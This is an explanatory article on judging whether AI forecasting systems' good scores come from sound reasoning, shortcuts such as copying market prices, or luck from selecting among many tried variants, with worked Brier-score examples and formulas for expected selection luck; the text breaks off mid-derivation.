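# Whether accurate AI forecasts come from sound reasoning or from selection among many strategies

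## Why an accurate forecaster may not be a good reasoner

AI forecasting is the use of computer systems, now mostly built on large language models, to put probabilities on undecided events, such as an election, a quarterly growth figure or the approval of a drug. A forecaster is any person or system that gives such probabilities. In early September 2026, two AI systems took the top places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. Hürriyet Daily News reports that a startup founder used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. These successes may show that such systems reason well about the future, or people may have tried a great many versions and the public heard only about those that happened to score well.

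An old swindle shows how selection can produce a record of accurate forecasts without sound reasoning. A man who knows nothing about a stock writes to 1,024 people, telling half of them that its price will rise over the next week and half that it will fall. When the week is over, he drops the 512 people who got the wrong call. He does the same each week with those who remain. After five weeks, 32 people have seen five correct calls. After ten weeks and 2,046 letters, one person has seen ten correct calls in a row.

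Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) give the general formula in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*. If a promoter starts with 2ⁿ·x recipients, x of them will have received only correct predictions after n rounds. In The Economist's *False hope* (2015), the promoter starts with 100,000 e-mails and ends with 98 believers. In the mathematician John Allen Paulos's version, found in Skepsis' *Letters from a clairvoyant*, the swindler also boasts of computer models and contacts in the trade, so the victim gets an explanation along with the record.

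The last recipient will probably reason that a guesser has one chance in 1,024 of getting ten calls right. That is correct for a guesser who wrote only to her, so she can more or less rule him out. She cannot rule out the mailing, because it was certain to leave someone with ten correct predictions. A skilled adviser could have sent the same ten letters. To tell the two apart, she would need to know how many other people got letters, which she can't learn from her own. If there was a mailing, the eleventh call has a 50% chance of being right. She can't conclude that the sender has no skill, either. Bailey and colleagues point out that a mediocre manager could use the same scheme to make a little skill look like a lot.

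A software developer who scores many versions of a forecasting system, here called variants, is in a position similar to the swindler's. Selection means using the scores to choose which variant to keep, enter or report. Selection luck is the part of the winner's score that came from chance and will not repeat on new questions. Bailey and colleagues call it "a similar kind of fraud" when a manager leaves out the number of trials, though they also think most people in finance who present such results honestly believe in them. The developer need not deceive anyone, since trying many versions and keeping the best is how people build software. Her variants may also differ in quality, unlike the swindler's letters, so selection can find one that is actually better.

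### One forecast, from question to probability

A typical AI forecaster in 2026 is a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a scaffold, a program that supplies the model's prompts, search tools, sub-agents and rules for combining answers. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes scaffolds ranging from a single prompt with a single answer to agents that keep searching the open web and adding to their evidence.

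*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a summer 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a forecast about a philanthropist-funded project to end the common cold and similar infections. The blogger asked an AI system made by the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the US rate of such infections would halve by 2040. After five minutes and $8, the system returned 7%, with 212 sources. It listed four obstacles: more than 200 viruses cause colds, the project's own plan puts products at least five to seven years away, people may not bother to use a daily spray against a mild illness, and the US has no routine count of colds that could confirm success. A second company's AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (a person with an exceptional forecasting record) gave 5 to 10%.

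The agreement among the three forecasters is only mildly reassuring, because they read much the same material and could all have made the same mistake. Nobody can check the answer before 2040.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several agents research the question separately, and each returns a probability with its reasoning. A supervisor agent looks for points on which they disagree and runs further searches to settle them. A statistical correction then pushes the probability away from 0.5, because language models tend to give estimates that are too close to it. For example, they may give 0.6 for an event with a true chance of 0.85. The researchers arrived at this design after trying others. When they asked a model to weigh up all the forecasts and give its own estimate, it did worse than a plain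 average. This is sensible engineering, and it can produce many variants, because somebody can change the number of agents, the wording of each prompt or the strength of the correction and then score the system again.

A forecaster's written explanation gives limited help in judging its reasoning. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, observe that current agents often discuss their evidence in prose and then give a probability without explicitly showing how they derived it from the evidence. The colds forecast seems to be an example. Its explanation describes the obstacles as a chain of requirements that must all be met, but the passage the blogger quotes gives no probability for any of them, so a reader cannot tell why the answer was 7% rather than 3% or 15%.

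Cao and colleagues built a scaffold that shows the steps behind a forecast. It starts from a base probability and multiplies the odds by a stated factor for each piece of evidence. To use invented numbers, a base probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. If one development doubles the odds and another multiplies them by 0.8, the odds become 0.4, which is a probability of about 29%. A reader can dispute each factor, but the factors may still be bad.

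### Scoring forecasts

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over the questions. Lower scores are better. Three made-up questions show how it is calculated.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the central bank cut its rate in June? | 0.8 | yes (1) | 0.04 |
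| Will the drug win approval this year? | 0.3 | no (0) | 0.09 |
| Will the minister resign by autumn? | 0.6 | no (0) | 0.36 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.49, so their average over the three forecasts, the Brier score, is about 0.163. Someone who gives every event a probability of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

A forecaster gets her best expected Brier score, where lower is better, only by reporting her true belief. Suppose she thinks an event has a 70% chance and reports a probability r. Her expected score is 0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r², which simplifies to (r − 0.7)² + 0.21 and is lowest at r = 0.7. She expects 0.21 if she reports 0.7, 0.30 if she reports 1, and 0.25 if she reports 0.5. Statisticians call a measure with this property strictly proper. The percentage of correct calls is not strictly proper, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) notes, because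 forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same.

The remaining 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the event, and even a forecaster who knew the exact odds would score 0.21 on average. This uncertainty varies between questions, so Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. Cao and colleagues ran their scaffold with the model GPT-5.4 on Kalshi questions from spring 2026 and it scored 0.052 on finance and 0.212 on sports. Market prices scored 0.076 and 0.226 on the same questions. Most of the difference between the finance and sports scores therefore comes from the questions, and the forecaster's own contribution is the much smaller gap between its scores and the market's.

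A proper scoring rule makes honest forecasts best on average, but a contest rewards the top score, which an overconfident forecaster can win. If the answers to twenty questions all depend on one election with even odds, an honest forecaster answers 0.5 to each and scores 0.25 whoever wins. A gambler who picks a winner and answers every question with certainty scores a perfect 0 half the time and the worst possible score, 1, the other half. The gambler's average is worse, but if a hundred such gamblers enter, one will almost surely come first. Paleka and colleagues warn that the top system in a comparison of many may owe its place to this kind of overconfidence, though they add that it is unclear whether current models bet so consistently on one outcome.

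Where the questions come from matters as much as the formula. A backtest uses questions whose answers are already known and limits the system to information published before the answer. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) uses 287 questions set as of 1 July 2026. One is whether the first estimate of British growth in the second quarter would exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The quarter was over by then, but the statistics office did not publish its estimate until 13 August, so a fair test has to hide everything published from July on. If some of that information reaches the system, a problem called temporal leakage, the score is a poor measure of forecasting ability.

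A live test records forecasts before anyone knows the answers, so the answers can't leak, but the results take weeks or months. A developer can rerun a backtest every day with a slightly different prompt, so backtest scores are more likely to benefit from lucky selection among prompts.

A live test does not rule out selection, though. The swindler mailed all his letters before the stock moved, and his victim still received ten correct predictions in a row.

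The standard precaution is a holdout, a set of questions that the developer keeps aside during the work and uses only to score the finished system. It works if she uses it once. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2016), in *Backtest overfitting in financial markets*, explain why repeated use fails with the example of a headache pill that does nothing. If a trial wrongly declares a useless pill effective 5% of the time, a company that tests twenty colours of it should expect one success. Similarly, a developer who scores twenty variants on the holdout and reports the best is using the holdout to select a variant, and its score may be due to luck.

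### Three explanations of a good score

If a system has a good score and nothing leaked, one explanation is that it was picked from many variants and its score was partly luck. In that case its advantage should shrink on any new questions, so questions of exactly the same kind are enough to expose the luck. Bailey and colleagues simulated this in a 2014 paper, using strategies with no skill. They generated random price paths, cut each in half and picked the path with the best Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) in the first half. The winners' ratios centred on about 1.7 in the first half and about 0 in the second. Real forecasting systems would fall back to their real quality, which may be well above zero.

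The second explanation is that the forecaster uses a shortcut, a rule that scores well without any understanding of the event, such as copying a market price. Paleka and colleagues point out that a system that finds the current crowd forecast can match the crowd simply by copying it. They also found that weak classifiers reached over 80% accuracy on yes-or-no questions that other researchers had generated from news articles, so those questions contained clues to their own answers. If a forecaster relies on a reliable shortcut, its score will hold on new questions of the same kind as long as there are prices to copy or clues to find, and collapse where there are none. A live test on new but similar questions therefore exposes luck very well but cannot distinguish a shortcut from sound reasoning.

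Withholding market prices from agents is a more informative test of whether they copy them. Wang and colleagues blocked pages from known prediction-market sites, and the leading agents were still about as accurate as market prices on 54 questions that had a market. This is evidence against simple copying, but the sample is small, and an ordinary news story that mentions the odds could get past the block.

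Sound reasoning, the third explanation, means reaching a probability from relevant evidence by steps that would also work on other questions. A forecaster who reasons this way should score steadily on new questions of the same kind and have at least some success on different ones, though how much is hard to say. Alur and colleagues note in their review of research on people that superforecasters do not necessarily keep their edge in another domain. Failure on unfamiliar questions therefore doesn't prove that the earlier score came from a shortcut. Success on them is better evidence of how the forecaster reasons, because neither luck nor copying would be likely to produce it.

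Most real systems probably owe their accuracy to a mixture of reasoning, luck and shortcuts. Bailey and colleagues suspect that strategies that beat the market in backtests reflect "some combination of valid insight, boosted by some degree of overfitting". (Overfitting is fitting a strategy to accidents of the data used to tune it.) In a hypothetical example where lower scores are better, a variant scores 0.16 on the questions used to select it, 0.18 on fresh questions of the same kind and difficulty, and 0.21 on fresh questions without access to market prices. Always answering 0.5 would score 0.25, so the variant's original advantage was 0.09. Roughly 0.02 of that was luck and 0.03 came from the prices. The remaining 0.04 may be reasoning, or may include a shortcut that nobody has thought to block.

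### Questions that no score will settle in time

For a trader who asks about next week, it hardly matters how much of a forecaster's accuracy comes from luck, shortcuts, or sound reasoning. If it came from luck, she will find out within a few months and lose some money. If it came from a shortcut that keeps working, she may not mind, unless the shortcut was copying market prices, which she could have looked up for free.

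The person who asked about colds in 2040 can't reasonably wait fourteen years for a score, so any trust in the 7% has to come from the system's record on shorter questions. Correct answers that came from luck don't support the 7%, and answers copied from prediction markets support it only if there is also a good market on colds in 2040. Answers that came from sound reasoning support it only if reasoning that works over three months also works over fourteen years. An Astral Codex Ten post on open problems in forecasting mentions one study of twenty-five-year forecasts, but it covers people, not AI systems.

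Policy questions pose a bigger problem because some of them can never be scored. The same post imagines someone asking in 2025 whether a Democratic victory the next year would make a weak economy in 2027 more probable. A forecaster might rightly say yes because a bad economy in 2026 would cause both the win and the continued slump. The person asking, however, wants to know whether a Democratic win would hurt the economy. Checking that would require seeing 2027 both with and without the win, but only one of these will happen. About a year before the post, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute found that the AI systems they tested did significantly worse than usual even on questions that only ask how likely one event is if another happens.

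The institute's researchers are now trying to get around this problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows, as often as they like, and score causal forecasts against the outcomes. A good result would still have to carry over from a game to a real country. Customers already use AI forecasts without such evidence. According to Hürriyet Daily News, the forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for the regulation of its industry.

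## Finding out how many strategies were tried

Anyone who relies on a forecasting system's track record needs to know how many versions its developer scored before settling on the final one. Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that this number can grow easily, because start-ups wipe a bot's memory after a backtest, change its instructions or sources, and rerun the same questions as often as they like. A human forecaster can't be retested this way because she would remember the answers.

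The number of versions a developer tried matters only if she compared them on the same questions that produced the published score. If she scores 500 variants on last year's questions and publishes the winner's score on them, all 500 count, but none do if she instead publishes its score from a holdout that she used only once. So for each choice made in building a system, a reader has to find out what the developer compared, on which questions, and whether those questions also produced the published score.

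### Prompts

Prompts are the easiest thing to vary. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared 37 variations on a plain request for a probability. One first asked for the historical frequency of similar events, another warned against overconfidence, and another had the model repeat the question before answering. The researchers tested each prompt on four language models, using the same 100 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. The answers became known in December 2024, after the models' training data ended.

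The researchers had registered two analyses in advance. In the simpler one, eight prompts beat the plain request at the usual 5% significance level (their table includes a ninth that the text omits). The best prompt, which asks the model to think in frequencies, lowered the Brier score by 0.019. The four models' average scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227. If only that prompt had been tested, luck alone would produce a difference that large about once in a thousand tries.

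A developer who reported only that prompt would seem to have a strong result, but it is much weaker as one of 37 that were tried. If every prompt were useless, about two would still differ significantly from the plain request by chance, and one of those would look like an improvement. Nine prompts did significantly better, but those results are not independent, because the researchers measured every prompt against the same plain request. If that request happened to do badly on these 100 questions, most of the other prompts would look good by comparison, and 25 of the 37 did score better. Three improvements remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

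The simpler analysis also treats four models' answers to one question as separate evidence. The main analysis accounts for the overlap, and no improvement in it remains significant after the correction. The only reliable effects came from two prompts that made the forecasts worse, one of which told the model to use Bayesian reasoning. The published table for this analysis appears to apply the correction twice. It lists 0.128 as the frequency prompt's uncorrected p-value, but that is the value after one correction, and the uncorrected value should be about 0.01. This doesn't change the conclusion, because the effect is no longer significant after one correction.

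Schoenegger and colleagues then tested 18 more prompts: longer ones that combined the winners, some from published work, and some from automatic prompt writers. They reused the same 100 questions, which favoured the winners because any luck specific to those questions could help them again. Even so, no combination's gain remained significant after the correction in either analysis, and none exceeded the gain from the best single prompt.

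Readers can count the attempts here because the researchers registered their plan and printed every prompt in an appendix. They couldn't do so from a product page that shows one polished prompt.

### Settings for combining forecasts

A language model can give quite different answers to the same question on different runs, so developers often average several, which brings further choices. Alur and colleagues used one set of 498 ForecastBench questions to compare ways of pooling ten forecasts, kinds of supervisor and methods of statistical correction. The plain average scored 0.1140, the version with the chosen supervisor 0.1125 and the corrected version 0.1076. The last score is also the headline result, slightly better than the 0.1110 that human superforecasters scored on the same questions.

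The published score therefore comes from questions that were also used to help choose the design. The system scores 0.0034 better than the superforecasters, which is less than the 0.0064 gained by correcting the plain average. Alur and colleagues claim only that their system is statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, and that claim would hold even if some of the score came from luck.

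Their correction multiplies the log odds of each forecast by a fixed number. As a precaution that a reader can check, they also used √3, about 1.73, because an earlier paper had proposed it, even though 2.27 worked best on their benchmark. Multiplying by √3 turns a forecast of 0.6 into 0.67, where 2.27 would have made it 0.72. This choice lost them a little accuracy on the benchmark, but it kept luck on the new questions from influencing the number. Such luck could still have influenced their choice among correction methods.

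A developer who runs an unchanged system five times and reports the best score has selected from five tries. Alur and colleagues report two scores, 0.1182 and 0.1199, for what they describe as the same single-forecast baseline on the same questions. The difference of 0.0017 presumably reflects randomness in the model's answers, and it is slightly larger than the supervisor's gain over the plain average. The supervisor may well help, since an average of ten forecasts varies less than a single one. Because scores can vary this much between runs, a careful report states how many runs its score averages.

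### Training that rewards correct outcomes

Developers can also train the language model itself on past questions by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, each answer receives a reward based on what happened, and training makes answers like those with higher rewards more likely. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) used 33 training steps, each with 64 questions and eight answers per question, for a total of 16,896 scored attempts.

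A reader should count the trained models that the researchers scored on the test questions. Attempts made during training do not belong in the count, because training fits the model to the training questions, and a test on later questions then shows how much of that fit carries over.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a fairly small model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They compared four training methods on 1,265 later questions, and the best, ReMax, scored 0.199 (lower is better). They then added 100,000 machine-written training questions, pooled seven answers per question and scored 0.190 on the same test set. The model scored 0.215 before training, OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202, and market prices scored best at 0.151.

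Selection among a handful of versions cannot easily explain the gain over the untrained model. The lead over o1 is less certain. It is significant at the 5% level for the pooled ReMax model, but a competing version with a score of 0.192 just misses that level, and the test does not correct for picking the better of the two.

The number of passes through the training questions is also worth checking. Turtel and colleagues showed the model each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes caused severe overfitting, in which the model in effect learned what had happened. How the developers decided when to stop training is worth checking too. A developer who saves a copy of the model every hour and keeps the one with the best test score has selected again, though the paper may describe the result as a single training run. Rewarding a model based on outcomes can also damage its reasoning.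 *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns that a model may learn to rationalise whatever happened.

### Automated search

A program that writes and scores variants can try thousands in a day. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Google's ERA. A language model rewrites forecasting software, a computer runs and scores the new version, and the system picks one of the versions so far to rewrite next. It ranks them by score and adds a bonus that shrinks each time it builds on a version, so it favours good programs but can return to a neglected one when it gets stuck.

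One of ERA's tasks was to forecast weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories during the 2024–25 season. Each run scored 2,000 programs. For each forecasting period, the system chose a program by its performance over the preceding six weeks and used it to forecast the weeks that followed. If a program did well in those six weeks by luck, that luck would not carry over to the later weeks, so trying many programs need not have made ERA look more accurate than it was. ERA's average error over the season was 26 on the weighted interval score, a measure for forecasts that give ranges, where lower is better. The official ensemble, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) coordinates from the forecasts of expert teams, scored 29.

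Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, attribute virtually all of this advantage to corrected data. ERA had used hospital figures as they stood in May 2025, after months of corrections, while the expert teams had only the provisional figures available at the time. ERA and the ensemble did equally well where the latest figure later changed by 1% or less, but ERA's error was 31% lower where it changed by more than a quarter. Neither a full count of the programs nor the separation between choosing and forecasting would have revealed this difference in data.

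In *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) then tested a revised version of ERA in real time, forecasting influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus during the 2025–26 season. It consistently matched or beat the CDC ensembles, and Bracher and Funk add that it topped the leaderboard for all three diseases. The revised system averages many machine-written models instead of picking a single winner as the old one did. This was probably a sensible change, because averaging reduces the effect of any one model's luck, but we can't tell from the live result how much it contributed.

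For automated searches, a reader should look for the number of candidates per run, the number of runs and the data behind each reported score. In an influenza comparison by Aygün and colleagues, ERA reached an error of 93.07 in 128 attempts with the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the best of 1,000 independent attempts by the same model had an error of 106.55. Guided search evidently gets further per attempt than repetition, so attempt counts from the two methods do not measure the same amount of searching. Both scores are the best of three experiments and come from the validation data, on which ERA was optimizing its performance, so they do not directly measure how well either method would forecast new weeks.

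### Several entries by one team

A team that enters five bots in a contest has five chances of a good result, even if nobody can know the answers in advance. It can then present the best one as its system and leave out the other four.

Metaculus (2026) separates two kinds of comparison in its benchmark FutureEval. For the model leaderboard, Metaculus itself runs the major language models with one standard prompt, so a laboratory can't try fifty prompts and submit the best, though the standard prompt may suit some models better than others. In the bot tournaments, which pay $175,000 in prizes a year, developers enter systems of their own design and may have tuned them as much as they liked.

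The FutureEval announcement gives no limit on entries per team, so a reader has to check the rules of the particular tournament. For ForecastBench, a reader has to check the rules in force on the day of the submission. The limit that matters is the number of bots per team, since a team could exceed a limit per account if it can open several accounts. If forty teams may enter three bots each, the winner could be the best of 120. It also matters whether a team may replace a bot halfway through or test versions privately before one appears in public. Several bots with nearly the same name on the leaderboard are a fairly good sign that one team has more than one entry.

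### Questions, periods and measures

A developer with only one finished system can still choose what to test it on. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much this choice can change a method's ranking. They took 13 methods for predicting the next values in a series of numbers, such as electricity use, and ranked them on every possible selection from 13 datasets. Most studies report about four datasets, and there are 715 ways to choose four out of 13. With a suitable choice, six of the 13 methods (46%) could be ranked first, and ten (77%) could be ranked in the top three. Testing on six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%.

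Roque and colleagues also count a random choice of a few unrepresentative datasets as cherry-picking, so it can happen without cheating. Deliberate choice can mislead even more, as *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) demonstrates with an intentionally silly method for classifying series. The method discards the first quarter of every series and then does exactly what the standard method does. It beat the standard method on all twenty datasets that the researchers picked, but it was plainly a bad idea on the whole archive. They point out that an outsider can hardly ever tell whether someone picked a subset before or after seeing the results.

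An outsider can at least compare the reported questions with the full list. *Do Your Own Research* gives results for all 265 test questions and for a subset of 104 with market prices between 0.30 and 0.70. The subset is useful because a forecaster gets little credit for agreeing that a near-certain event will happen. The researchers call the subset pre-declared, and a dated document would make this easy to verify.

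The choice of period can matter just as much. Bracher and Funk found that a single week's forecasts, dated 28 December 2024, accounted for 28% of ERA's total advantage over the CDC ensemble. Hospital figures are especially prone to revision over the holidays. If the comparison had begun in January, the same system would have had a noticeably smaller advantage.

Researchers can also try several ways of scoring forecasts. When a model failed to give a readable probability in the test, Turtel and colleagues scored the answer as 0.25, as if it had said 50%. In training, they gave such answers the worst possible score, 1. Both rules are defensible, but a model that often fails to answer would look much worse under the second. They also simulated bets on the model's forecasts under three rules for which bets to place, and reported all three results. If they had reported only the most profitable,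 readers would not have known it was the best of three. A poor measure causes another problem in automated search, because the search can find programs that score well without forecasting well. Martinson and colleagues report that measuring errors on a logarithmic scale prevented this in their system.

A developer who can choose among four sets of questions, three periods and three measures has 36 ways to present the results of one finished system. With all the forecasts in a spreadsheet, the developer can check every version in an afternoon.

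### Results that nobody publishes

The last selection happens after the developers have finished, when news outlets choose which results to report. According to Hindustan Times, the Kalshi account that grew from $35 to $1.94 million had the sixth-best return in the exchange's history. An account ranked that high makes the news because of its rank, so the number of tries behind the story is closer to the number of people who have traded on Kalshi than to the number of strategies this trader considered.

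The same article includes two less impressive results. Preseen, the trader's firm, missed the top five in the Metaculus Cup. FutureSearch, whose bot came fifth, had made 6% since June on a portfolio that started at $100,000. These results are probably a better guide to what an AI forecaster usually earns, and they were published only because the cup gave a journalist a reason to ask. A firm whose bot lost money has little reason to announce it. Contests have an advantage because their public lists of entrants include the losers. An outsider who hears of a private success can ask how many similar projects the firm has started and what became of them, but will usually have to take the answer on trust.

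### What to ask, and what to assume without an answer

A developer who has kept records should be able to answer these questions in an hour or so:

- How many versions did you score on the questions behind this result, including those you dropped and repeated runs of the same version?
- Which questions did you use to choose between versions, and had anybody seen scores on the final test questions by then?
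- If a program did the searching, how many candidates did it score, in how many runs, and how did you choose between the runs?
- How many bots has your team entered in this contest and in others, and how did the rest of them do?
- When did you fix the questions, the period and the measure, and is there a dated record?
- May I see the scores of all the versions, question by question?

The last request is the most valuable because only the scores show how similar the versions were. Trying forty near-copies of one prompt is much less likely to produce a high score by luck than trying forty different designs.

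If the developer won't say how many strategies it tried, a reader can still work out a minimum by counting every version that was scored on the questions behind the headline result and whose score appears in the paper, its appendices, the company's blog or the public history of the code. This means adding up options rather than multiplying them, because the developer may have varied only one setting at a time. With four settings and three options for each, that would produce nine versions (the starting version and two alternatives for each setting) rather than all 81 possible combinations.

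| Work | Minimum | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| Schoenegger and colleagues | 56 prompts | the plain request, 37 variations and 18 later prompts, on 100 questions |
| Alur and colleagues | 15 settings | methods of pooling, supervision and correction, on 498 questions |
| Turtel and colleagues | 6 trained models | four training methods, then two with the larger training set, on 1,265 questions |
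| Aygün and colleagues | 37 strategies | 8 copies of existing models, 26 hybrids and at least 3 ideas from AI research tools, on three weeks of forecasts |

According to its abstract, ERA generated 14 models that outperformed the CDC ensemble. These were 14 of at least 37 models tested on three forecast dates in April 2025. The count of 37 excludes the thousands of programs that ERA discarded during its search, because the search scored them on earlier weeks.

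When no table lists the strategies tried, a report's wording can help show how many there were. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) presents the "most successful pipeline we arrive at", which trains small models to match market prices on 512 Polymarket questions. The phrase implies that at least two pipelines were tried. Similarly, a product called version 4 suggests at least four versions, though its maker may not have scored them all on the same questions.

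A developer's budget limits how many strategies they could have tried, but usually only very loosely. Jeffrey Liang, who built the bot that won the Metaculus Cup, estimates he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data. At the $8 FutureSearch charged for the colds forecast, $2,000 buys 250 forecasts, enough to score two versions of a bot on 100 questions. If a stripped-down test run costs one cent, the same money is enough to score 2,000 versions on those questions. His modest spending is weak evidence that he tried only a few strategies.

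The number of versions a reader can see is a minimum, almost certainly lower than the number the developer tried. She may still overestimate how much luck to expect if she treats fifteen similar versions as fifteen independent attempts. But if the advantage disappears after she fairly adjusts for the versions she can see, she doesn't need to know about the others.

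## Calculating how good the luckiest of many would look

A reader who knows roughly how many variants (N) a developer scored can calculate how good the best of them would look if it were really no better than the rest. She multiplies the standard deviation that chance produces in a single score by the number of standard deviations that usually separate the luckiest of N chance results from the average. The product is the expected selection luck.

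### The noise in a single score

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.7, and that is its true chance. The forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically stray from their average, is about 0.18. It is 0.24 for a forecast of 0.8 that matches the true chance, and zero for a forecast of 0.5, which scores 0.25 either way. The examples below assume 0.15 for a typical question. That is a guess of roughly the right size, and anyone with a system's scores for each question can replace it with the real figure.

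Averaging over independent questions divides the noise by the square root of the number of questions. With 200 questions, the noise falls to 0.15/√200, or about 0.0106. A variant whose true Brier score is 0.180 will score between about 0.169 and 0.191 two times in three.

This holds only if the questions are independent. If the 200 questions come in groups of four and each group depends on one election, the developer effectively has about 50 questions, and the noise doubles to 0.021. Every estimate of luck below would double too.

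### The luckiest of N draws

Now suppose a developer scores N variants that are all equally good, and that their luck is independent. Each score is the same true score plus some noise, and for an average over 200 questions the noise roughly follows the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The variant that wins is the one with the luckiest noise. Its expected advantage is

luck = K(N) × noise in one score,

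where K(N) is the average size of the largest of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For two draws K is 0.56, and for three it is 0.85.

K grows roughly like √(2 ln N). The expected number of draws above a height t is N times the chance that a single draw exceeds t, and the largest draw usually lies near the height where this expected number is one. The chance of exceeding t falls roughly like e^(−t²/2), and setting this equal to 1/N gives t = √(2 ln N).

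This formula has the right growth rate but gives a poor estimate, because its derivation leaves out a factor that makes high draws rarer. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, compared it with exact values. It gives 2.80 for 50 draws, when the true value is 2.25, and even for a billion draws it gives 6.44 instead of 6.09. They recommend against using it unless N is enormous.

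Overestimating luck can lead researchers to miss real signals. DasGupta and colleagues simulated 10,000 measurements, 60 of which contained a weak but real signal. A threshold of √(2 ln N) picked out about six of the 60 on average. Lower thresholds, closer to the typical size of the largest draw, picked out as many as 14 but controlled false alarms somewhat less strictly.

Bailey and colleagues give a better approximation with two terms, which Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned into a formal test for investment strategies:

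K(N) ≈ (1 − γ) · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a normal draw stays below with probability p, e is about 2.718, and γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The expected number of the N draws above the value in the first term is 1, and the expected number above the value in the second is 1/e. In the upper tail of a bell curve, each further increase of about the same size divides the expected number by e again. The largest of many draws therefore approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, whose average is the first value plus γ times the gap between the two values. With 100 draws, the two values are 2.326 and 2.680, so K is about 2.326 + 0.577 × 0.354, or 2.53.

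| Variants (N) | K(N), exact | Two-term formula | √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.57 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.53 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.72 |

The exact values come from numerical integration, since K has no simple formula for large N. Going from ten variants to a thousand only about doubles the luck, so a reader who knows the count only to within a factor of two can still estimate the luck fairly well. A developer can easily reach a high count. Bailey and colleagues point out that seven settings with two options each make 128 combinations, for which K is already above 2.6.

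With 100 variants and 200 questions, the expected luck is 2.51 × 0.0106, or about 0.027. If every variant has a true Brier score of 0.180, the best will appear to score about 0.153. For comparison, the best of the 37 prompts that Schoenegger and colleagues tested lowered the score by 0.019.

The luck in any one search will differ from this average. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for how much the largest draw varies. For 100 draws its standard deviation is about 0.43, so the luck in this example will usually be between 0.022 and 0.031, and a lead of 0.03 would be unremarkable.

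### How many questions would keep the luck small

The same formula shows how many questions a developer needs if she wants the expected luck to stay below some tolerance d:

questions = (K(N) × noise per question / d)²

For 100 variants and a tolerance of 0.005, the developer needs (2.51 × 0.15 / 0.005)², or about 5,700 questions. Ten variants would need about 2,100 and a thousand about 9,500. Going from 100 variants to a thousand less than doubles the number of questions required, while halving the tolerance quadruples it. A developer who used √(2 ln N) for 100 variants would overestimate the number required as 8,300.

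Bailey and colleagues derived the finance version of this formula, with years of price history in place of questions. Someone who tries seven independent strategies with no skill on two years of data should expect the best to show a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1. With five years of data, reaching the same ratio takes 45 strategies. They call the minimum length of price history given by the formula necessary but not sufficient for avoiding overfitting, since a strategy can be overfitted on a longer record too.

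Few forecasters could find 5,700 independent questions with known answers. The test sets described so far had between 100 and 1,265. A developer who can't make the luck small can still score the winner once on a holdout. On a holdout of 200 questions, that score would have the ordinary noise of 0.0106 but no selection luck.

The formula also assumes that the number of variants stays fixed as the number of questions grows, but many developers keep adjusting a system until it reaches a target. In *How should you discount your backtest PnL?*, Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2019) modelled this at an investment firm. Their researcher has a working strategy, but if its backtest falls short of the firm's required Sharpe ratio, she adjusts it until it passes. They assume that every adjustment improves the backtest but makes future results slightly worse, which they admit may seem pessimistic.

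For typical values, the backtested performance in this model is about twice what the strategy later earns. Rej and colleagues say this matches their experience and seems to be the industry's standard discount. More data doesn't solve the problem, because the researcher stops near the target however long the record is. If the firm requires a ratio of 0.7, the true ratio is 0.5 and the adjustments lower it by a tenth, even a very long backtest overstates future performance by a factor of about 1.6. So a developer who stops on reaching a target should report the target as well as the count.

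### When some variants really are better

A developer tries different designs because she expects some to be better than others. Suppose the true scores of her 100 variants also follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.010. The measured scores then differ because of both skill and noise. The variances (squared standard deviations) of skill and noise add up, so the standard deviation of the measured scores is √(0.010² + 0.0106²), or about 0.0146.

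The winner should lead the average variant by 2.51 × 0.0146, or about 0.037. To estimate how much of that lead is real, the developer multiplies it by the share of the variance that comes from skill:

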